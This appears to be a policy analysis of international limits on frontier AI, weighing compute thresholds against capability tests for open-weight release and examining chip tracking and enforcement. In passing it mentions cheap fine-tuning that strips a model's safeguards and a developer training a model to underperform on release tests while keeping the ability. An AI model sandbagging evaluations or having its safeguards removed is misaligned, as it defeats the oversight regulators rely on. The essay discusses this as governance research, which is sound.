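A developer has to plan a training run's compute in advance, so inspectors can refuse permission before the model exists. Hausenloy and colleagues think this power to refuse early is essential, because a system might become dangerous during training, before anyone has audited it. They point out that governments regulate biological weapons without waiting for someone to build one.

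Compute is also easier to count than the alternatives. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler compare several in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues draw on in their review of treaty proposals. The number of parameters tends to rise with training compute but is harder to monitor. The quality of training data has no standard measure, and a model's design is hard to express as a number.

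A numerical limit also gives the parties less to dispute. Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which limited US and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Negotiators had to agree only on how to estimate the size of an explosion, not on which weapons were destabilising. Similarly, American and Chinese inspectors who disagreed about whether a model was dangerous could still agree that its developer had used 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

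A limit on open release would need precise definitions, as the difficulties with merged and distilled models show. For example, the MIRI draft counts either the total number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its count by switching to 8-bit numbers.

### What a compute limit misses

Because a fixed limit allows stronger models every year, Heim and Koessler think regulators may need to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would be very fast for an international body.

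Sara Hooker makes a more basic objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), which Scholefield and colleagues also discuss. She argues that the link between compute and capability is an unreliable basis for predicting risk because it is an observed pattern, not a law of nature.

The link between compute and capability is weakest for specific dangers. A compute limit would treat O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models the same as the unfiltered ones, which knew much more about biological threats. It would therefore give developers no reason to filter their data. Capability can also rise with hardly any change in total compute, as when DeepSeek doubled V3's score in competition mathematics with a little reinforcement learning.

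Some dangerous changes to a model take so little compute that no practical limit would catch them. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than $0.20.

The range of proposed thresholds suggests that nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds from 10^21 FLOP, in a treaty proposed by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10^25 FLOP, proposed by the campaign group PauseAI. Intelsat for AGI would start at 10^27 FLOP, a million times the lowest. Some of this spread reflects different aims, since a threshold for supervision can reasonably be lower than one for a ban, but the spread is far too wide for aims alone to explain.

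### Why limit capability?

A capability limit would apply to dangerous abilities directly, so a developer could publish a large model that was no use to attackers but not a small one that would help them. It would also give developers a reason to remove those abilities before release.

The MIRI draft limits training by compute, though Scher and colleagues write that they "would prefer to limit training based on the capabilities of the trained system." They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

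That is a good reason to limit training by compute, but a much weaker reason to limit publication that way, because by then the model exists and inspectors can test it. An agreement could therefore limit what outsiders train by compute and what they publish by capability.

#### Tests can miss abilities

A release test would have to be reliable, because nobody can withdraw the weights afterwards. But small changes in the wording of a prompt can change a model's results, and testers can't anticipate every way someone might use the model. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

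Chance alone can hide a dangerous ability. Suppose inspectors ban publication of any model that completes a simulated network attack, and give each model ten attempts. A model that succeeds 10% of the time, as Kimi K3 may, would fail all ten with a probability of

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

The inspectors would clear the model about one time in three. They would need 29 attempts to bring that risk below 5%, and an attacker with a copy could make hundreds. They would also have to test a version without refusal training, since attackers can remove it, and allow for better scaffolds that people might build later.

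#### Tests can also exaggerate danger

A model that answers difficult biology questions can't necessarily help a beginner make a weapon. Scholefield and colleagues describe the researcher Luca Righetti's suggestion that evaluators start from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts succeed with a model's help, and work backwards to practical tests. Such trials are slow. One by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks and was too small to rule out a moderate effect. Leading open developers publish new models every few months, so a full trial for each would delay many releases and be expensive for a small developer.

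The result also depends on who evaluators assume will use the model. Zhang proposes describing an attacker by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model might be no help to a lone novice with a month to spare but save a state laboratory a year of work. If an agreement didn't specify the attacker, two honest evaluators could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Zhang suggests that evaluators write down their assumptions before testing, as medical researchers do when they register trial plans.

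#### Who would judge?

A joint project would have the staff and computers to run the tests, but it would be judging its competitors' products. Developers have an interest in finding their own models safe. Governments might be quicker to judge a rival country's models dangerous than their own.

Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. This could amount to a complete ban on open weights, because existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If regulators had to prove danger instead, harmful models would get through whenever the tests missed something. Who bears the burden of proof could matter more than the capability threshold.

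*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in deciding when governments should raise a compute limit. A condition that tracks the real risk is usually harder to verify than a simple one, such as a fixed date. Finke also expects companies with money at stake to satisfy the wording of a condition without regard to its purpose. In a release test, a company could do this by training its model to score badly while keeping the underlying ability, which someone else could restore with further training.

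Finke nevertheless ranks accuracy above ease of verification, assuming that governments willing to sign such an agreement would take the risks very seriously. Some of those governments might disagree, since one that suspected its rivals of cheating would have good reason to prefer a limit it could check for itself.

### Two models under both rules

Suppose an excluded developer trains Model A with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, and it completes the simulated network attack in four attempts out of ten. Another firm wants to train Model B with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Model B would be good at translation and summaries but would make no progress on the attack.

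| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Training limit of 10^25 FLOP | Lawful to train and publish | Unlawful to train |
| Capability test before publication | Lawful to train, unlawful to publish | Lawful to train and publish |
| Both | Lawful to train, unlawful to publish | Unlawful to train |
| Capability test only for models above 10^25 FLOP | Published without a test | Tested, then published |
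| Capability test only for models above 10^24 FLOP | Tested, then kept private | Tested, then published |

A compute limit could allow people to download a model that can attack networks, yet prevent anyone from making a model that can't, if the second takes more compute to train. The same mismatch already exists for general capability, since Kimi K2.5 far outscores Llama 3.1 405B, which took more than six times as much compute.

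The capability test classifies both models correctly, but the table assumes that the test is perfect and that the second firm knows in advance what Model B will be like. When that firm asks for permission to train, neither it nor the inspectors can be sure that the model will be harmless. A government that feared what might emerge in training would therefore still want a compute limit, and would have to accept losing some harmless models.

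Under a publication limit, the developer of Model A could still sell access through an API, screen requests and ban customers who misused the model. A firm that relied on open release to attract users would lose more from the limit.

### Combining compute and capability

Several proposals use compute to choose which models to examine and something closer to capability to decide what to do about them. Scholefield and colleagues, for example, recommend a treaty under which auditors would examine models above a compute threshold, along with the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

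The difficulty is deciding where to set the trigger. In the example, a trigger at 10^25 FLOP misses Model A. A lower trigger catches more of the dangerous models but also more harmless ones. A trigger at 10^24 would have covered the 50 to 100 models that Scher and colleagues counted, a number that well-staffed institutes could probably have managed. A trigger at 10^23 would have covered at least the 201 models that Epoch AI identified.

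PauseAI would add a capability criterion to its threshold to cover models that developers expect to be more capable than GPT-4, though it concedes that this is hard to predict and may be hard to enforce. If a model could be covered by meeting that criterion alone, the criterion would now matter far more than PauseAI's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because Microsoft's Phi-4 scores above GPT-4 on Epoch's index with less than a tenth of that compute.

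A developer could stage access by first giving a model to approved researchers, then selling access through an API, and publishing the weights only if nothing alarming happened. It can reverse every step except the last. Some laboratories already have similar policies. Zhang describes commitments under which a model that crosses a lower danger threshold goes only to verified users and one that crosses a higher threshold stays private. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking abilities. These commitments are voluntary, and nobody knows how well developers would keep them under commercial pressure. A period of API access can also give false reassurance, because the people most likely to misuse a model may wait for the weights.

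**Delayed release.** An agreement could instead require a fixed wait, perhaps six months, between a model's first sale and the publication of its weights. Inspectors would only need to check the dates to enforce it. If open models would otherwise trail the frontier by six to eight months, a six-month wait would put the newest ones 12 to 14 months behind. The extra time would help much more against hacking than against biological threats. The wait would also hurt developers whose models attract attention mainly while they are new.

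**A limit tied to public models.** Governments could allow anyone to publish a model that was no more dangerous than those already available to download. This would add almost no risk, and developers could still publish cheaper or more specialised models. But a strict version would permanently hold open models' dangerous abilities at today's level. If the rule allowed each release to be slightly more dangerous than the last, the increases would add up, so regulators would also need an absolute ceiling.

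A mistake in these designs would be harder to reverse than a mistake in a training limit. Finke expects governments to raise a compute limit in steps as they become more confident. If they raised it too far, they could lower it again and stop further training. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, before the United States and China had approved the change. But lowering the limit would not recover weights that developers had already published. This is a strong reason to let developers train at a new level for some time before anyone may publish at that level.

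### The law on open weights now

Current laws are much weaker than any of these designs. Zhang found in June 2026 that governments had mostly required developers to be transparent about biological and cyber risks, and had seldom specified which safeguards to use. British and American government bodies had recognised that restricting the release of the most advanced weights would be one of the strongest safeguards, but no clear procedure existed for deciding when to do it.

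#### The European Union

The European Union comes closest to a combined design. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose AI if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, images or video. Its developer must document the model for regulators and companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

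Article 53 of the AI Act exempts developers of open models from its documentation duties if they publish the weights and basic information about the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The duties on copyright and training data still apply. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that forbid commercial use, so a model released on the same terms as Mistral Large 2 would not qualify.

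The EU AI Act's open-source exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, whether or not the weights are public. DeepSeek-V4-Pro probably falls just below this threshold and Kimi K3 above it. But the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its abilities or reach are comparable.

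None of these duties bans publishing weights. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but that would do little about copies already downloaded. Gomes also warns that many small models that people can run at home fall below the thresholds for the Act's strictest duties. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a company that modifies one of these models and puts it to use can still be liable for the harm it causes.

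#### The United States

The United States considered restricting open weights and decided against it. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP and asked for a study of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration published that study in July 2024. It concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restrictions and advised the government to monitor the risks. That advice is now mainly of historical interest, because it predates open models stronger than Llama 3.1 and Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged developers to publish open-weight models.

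California has gone further than the federal government. Its law, SB 53, requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish how they manage serious risks, but it doesn't forbid them from releasing those models openly. No open model with a compute estimate in Epoch AI's data comes near that threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have placed stricter duties on developers of models above the threshold, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

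#### China

China mainly regulates AI services. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer AI to the public in mainland China, and services that could influence public opinion need a security assessment. The measures set no compute threshold and don't cover a company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public. In August 2025, the State Council called for more support for open-source AI as part of its plan to spread AI through the economy.

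Chinese developers kept publishing their strongest models in 2026, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer. A joint project that restricted open release would therefore have to persuade China and the United States to give up a policy they currently treat as an advantage.

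## Could limits on outside training and open release be enforced?

Governments could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs, because each one needs so many specialised chips that satellites can see the buildings that house them. Smaller runs are much harder to find. Stopping someone from publishing a finished model is a different problem, because the weights are only a file.

### Controlling the chips

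Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any group of chips large enough to be used to break an agreement must be supervised. Inspectors would then have to keep monitored chips within the rules, make sure new chips go to monitored sites, and find undeclared chips.

They expect the supervision of monitored chips to work well. Inspectors could work inside each data centre, with tamper-proof cameras and equipment to measure power use and network traffic. They could also rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If they still had doubts, they could cut the power. A lower threshold would add sites and raise the cost but wouldn't make the checks on each chip less reliable.

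New chips are traceable because so few companies can make them. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. Governments could follow each chip from the factory to its data centre, and halt production at any plant they couldn't track. Today's export controls are looser, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Full tracking should work better, but it would come too late for chips that are already missing.

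Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation shrinks. Satellites reliably identify data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly by their large cooling plants. A site a tenth of that size looks much like other commercial buildings. Sales records and company documents account for some of the chips that satellites miss. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think further work would leave about a million unaccounted for.

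The 10-megawatt figure is uncertain. It comes from a single study, in which a program that scans satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a government might also hide one. In that case, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the upper end would be difficult.

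Researchers have done less work on this task than on supervising known chips. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared also focus more on known chips, as does some of the newest technical work. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a way to check what a declared cluster has been running but does not address undeclared chips.

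### How large a run could go unnoticed?

At the speeds assumed earlier, a 100-day run of 10^27 FLOP needs about 290,000 H100s, 29 times the number at which satellite detection becomes reliable. A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 2,900, well below that threshold. A site with 10,000 H100s would take eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach 10^25.

Satellites alone therefore couldn't enforce a limit of 10^25. But an open-weight company is much easier to police than a secret government project. It has investors, customers, a record of chip purchases and staff who might talk. It also has to publish its model, so anyone can count the parameters and test what the model can do. If it performed far better than known methods allow at the threshold, inspectors would have good reason to demand the firm's records. That wouldn't prove a violation, because the firm might have found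 a better method. Testing the model also wouldn't help if nobody knew who had published it.

All this assumes that a large run needs a large site, which may not stay true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Nobody yet knows whether such methods can keep up with the frontier, but if they continue to improve, frontier runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. Governments could respond by lowering the number of chips anyone may own without monitoring, but *The Closing Window* points out that this would make tracking harder and more intrusive.

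### The MIRI draft's answer

Scher and colleagues would have governments register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents from the start, to help enforce their rule that training runs above 10^22 FLOP need approval. Governments would list the location, type and quantity of the chips in each of these clusters, update the list every 90 days and get permission before moving any of the chips.

Inspectors would look for the largest clusters first. Under the plan, they would monitor clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents from the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The plan's figures assume faster chips than the estimates above. At those speeds, 100 H100s would need 117 days to reach the draft's 10^24 limit, and 16 would need two years. So if the search kept to schedule, inspectors would reach most clusters at about the time those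 clusters could first complete an illegal run.

The search for chip clusters might not keep to schedule. Scher and colleagues think that finding 10,000 chips in one place is probably fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. The text of the agreement also sets a stricter deadline than the plan, giving governments only 120 days to find every cluster.

The inspection rules also have a gap. A country would have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the agreement's Executive Council approved the visit by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first two members, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. A veto would look suspicious, and both countries would keep using their own intelligence services, but the rules would not let either one force the other to admit inspectors.

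#### What it would cost

The draft would affect many people who have no interest in training a frontier model. A university department with 24 H100s would have to declare them and might have to move them to a larger facility. It would still own them and could use them remotely, which Scher and colleagues compare to renting from a cloud company. If inspectors couldn't verify what a facility was doing, its chips would have to stay off, even if the owner had done nothing wrong.

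Inspectors would also see the data behind every run above 10^22 FLOP, which could include health records, bank data and trade secrets. The draft requires supervised access and a log of who looked at what. Checking the limits on research would intrude further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check them and considers loss of privacy among their drawbacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, so governments could plausibly keep track of most of them, but millions of people have basic training in the field.

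Scher and colleagues admit most of this, acknowledging that their agreement would give up useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, risk leaks of sensitive information and give authoritarian governments tools they could abuse. They accept these drawbacks because they think the alternative may be human extinction. A government that shares that fear might accept them too, but one that mainly wants to keep better hacking tools out of circulation, or to protect a joint project's lead, would find them very hard to justify.

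Better chips could eventually make enforcement less intrusive. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a global registry of chips, identity checks on computing providers' customers, and hardware that automatically enforces a FLOP limit. They acknowledge that some of these mechanisms, particularly the hardware changes, aren't ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip controls able to withstand a capable government are two to five years away. New hardware wouldn't help find old chips.

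### Controlling publication

Kimi K3's weights would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A copy costs almost nothing to make and can cross a border in a few hours over a fast connection. Any control on publication therefore has to work before the first public copy exists.

Some developers of open models accept that this calls for more caution before release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends that tests of dangerous abilities trigger action at a lower level for open models than for closed ones. Staff from Z.ai wrote the framework with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation. Its guidance is not binding.

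The developer is the best place to apply a limit, because inspectors who approved a training run know who made the model and where. They could approve a run on the condition that the firm keeps the weights private until the model passes a test, and refuse later runs to a firm that broke that condition. The threat of refusal would work poorly on a firm that is about to close, and not at all on a thief or on someone who leaks the weights, as happened with the first Llama.

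Licence terms are a much weaker control, because they take effect only after people have the weights. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), Meta's licence prohibited military use, but people allegedly used its models for military purposes. To enforce a licence, developers have to discover the violation and deal with different laws in different countries, often against an opponent with more money.

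**Hosting sites** such as Hugging Face could refuse to list a model until its developer showed that it had passed the required tests. This would work for a famous release, which the site's staff would recognise, but would be much harder for the millions of lesser-known models, many of which are modified copies of others. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that sites remove models repeatedly linked to documented misuse, but by then the harm has begun and other people have copies. Gomes proposes that commercial distributors share legal responsibility for foreseeable harm. If that covered hosting sites, they would have a reason to check earlier, though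 they could still stop only casual users.

**Cloud providers** have some control even after release, because few people own enough chips to run the largest models. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse of these models therefore comes mostly from well-resourced attackers. A provider could refuse to offer a banned model, and could check who rents large clusters. But it might have to inspect confidential work to learn which model a customer is running on rented chips. It has no control over models that run on a customer's own machine.

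To preserve some outside research under a ban on publishing weights, *Beyond the Binary* suggests secure environments where people can experiment on a model without receiving its weights. That wouldn't help anyone who needs to run a model on their own computers.

### What if a country with strong open-weight developers stays outside?

These controls work only where a government enforces them, and most of the leading open-weight developers are in China. China isn't a founder of MacAskill's project, but it could stay in good standing by keeping below 10^27 FLOP, and its firms could keep publishing their models. If the project's members forbade their own firms to release models of similar strength, they would gain little safety, because anyone could download the Chinese ones. They would also give Chinese firms much of the market for open models.

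The MIRI draft avoids this by having the United States and China lead the coalition together. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint halt without wider enforcement would probably last a couple of years before someone else did. A shared ban on strong open releases might produce a similar delay, if open developers elsewhere are as far behind.

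Members could put pressure on an outside country mainly by withholding chips. The draft presumes that members won't sell it any, and Scher and colleagues suggest that members could also stop it renting them. This would work slowly against a country that already had a large stock of chips and its own factories, and China makes some of its own AI chips. The draft also allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes, but reserves force for preventing superintelligence. Few governments would bomb a data centre over a model that helps with hacking, and a strike would achieve nothing once the model was public.

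Members could instead block foreign download sites and forbid companies to use the model. Banks and hospitals would comply but criminals wouldn't, so these rules would hold back defenders more than attackers.

A member might also leave. The MIRI draft requires twelve months' notice, during which the departing country must surrender or disable its large clusters. Finke recommends four months, assuming that the NATO countries and China have signed and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Four months is about how long the fastest frontier data centre took to build, and he wants members to be able to respond in time if an outsider starts to catch up. Under either rule, once a country had left, its government could let its firms publish every model they had kept private.

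### Strict limits are harder to enforce

A lower training limit restricts more open models and requires inspectors to find smaller sites. The table uses the same chip speeds as before, along with Scher and colleagues' judgements of how hard sites of each size are to find.

| Training limit | H100s that could reach it in ten months | How hard is a site that size to find? | Open models allowed, of the thirteen compared earlier |
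|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 100,000 | Easy | 13 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10,000 | Probably fairly easy | 13 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 1,000 | Unclear | 11 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 100 | Starting to become difficult | 2 |

Inspectors could police a limit of 10^26 or 10^27 FLOP with some confidence, but either limit would have allowed every open model in that comparison, so governments that wanted to restrict such models would have to rely on publication rules, which a single uncooperative country can defeat. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prevented developers from training most of those models, but enforcing it would require monitoring like that in the MIRI draft.

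A limit of 10^25 is probably enforceable against companies that publish under their own names. It would give much less assurance about secret government projects, so rival states might not trust each other enough to keep to it.

Enforcement would also get harder every year if governments lowered the limit to keep up with better training methods. If efficiency triples annually, inspectors enforcing an agreement that began at 10^26 FLOP would need to find sites of 1,000 chips after two years and sites of 100 after four. Limits on research could slow these efficiency gains, but they are among the most intrusive parts of the MIRI draft.
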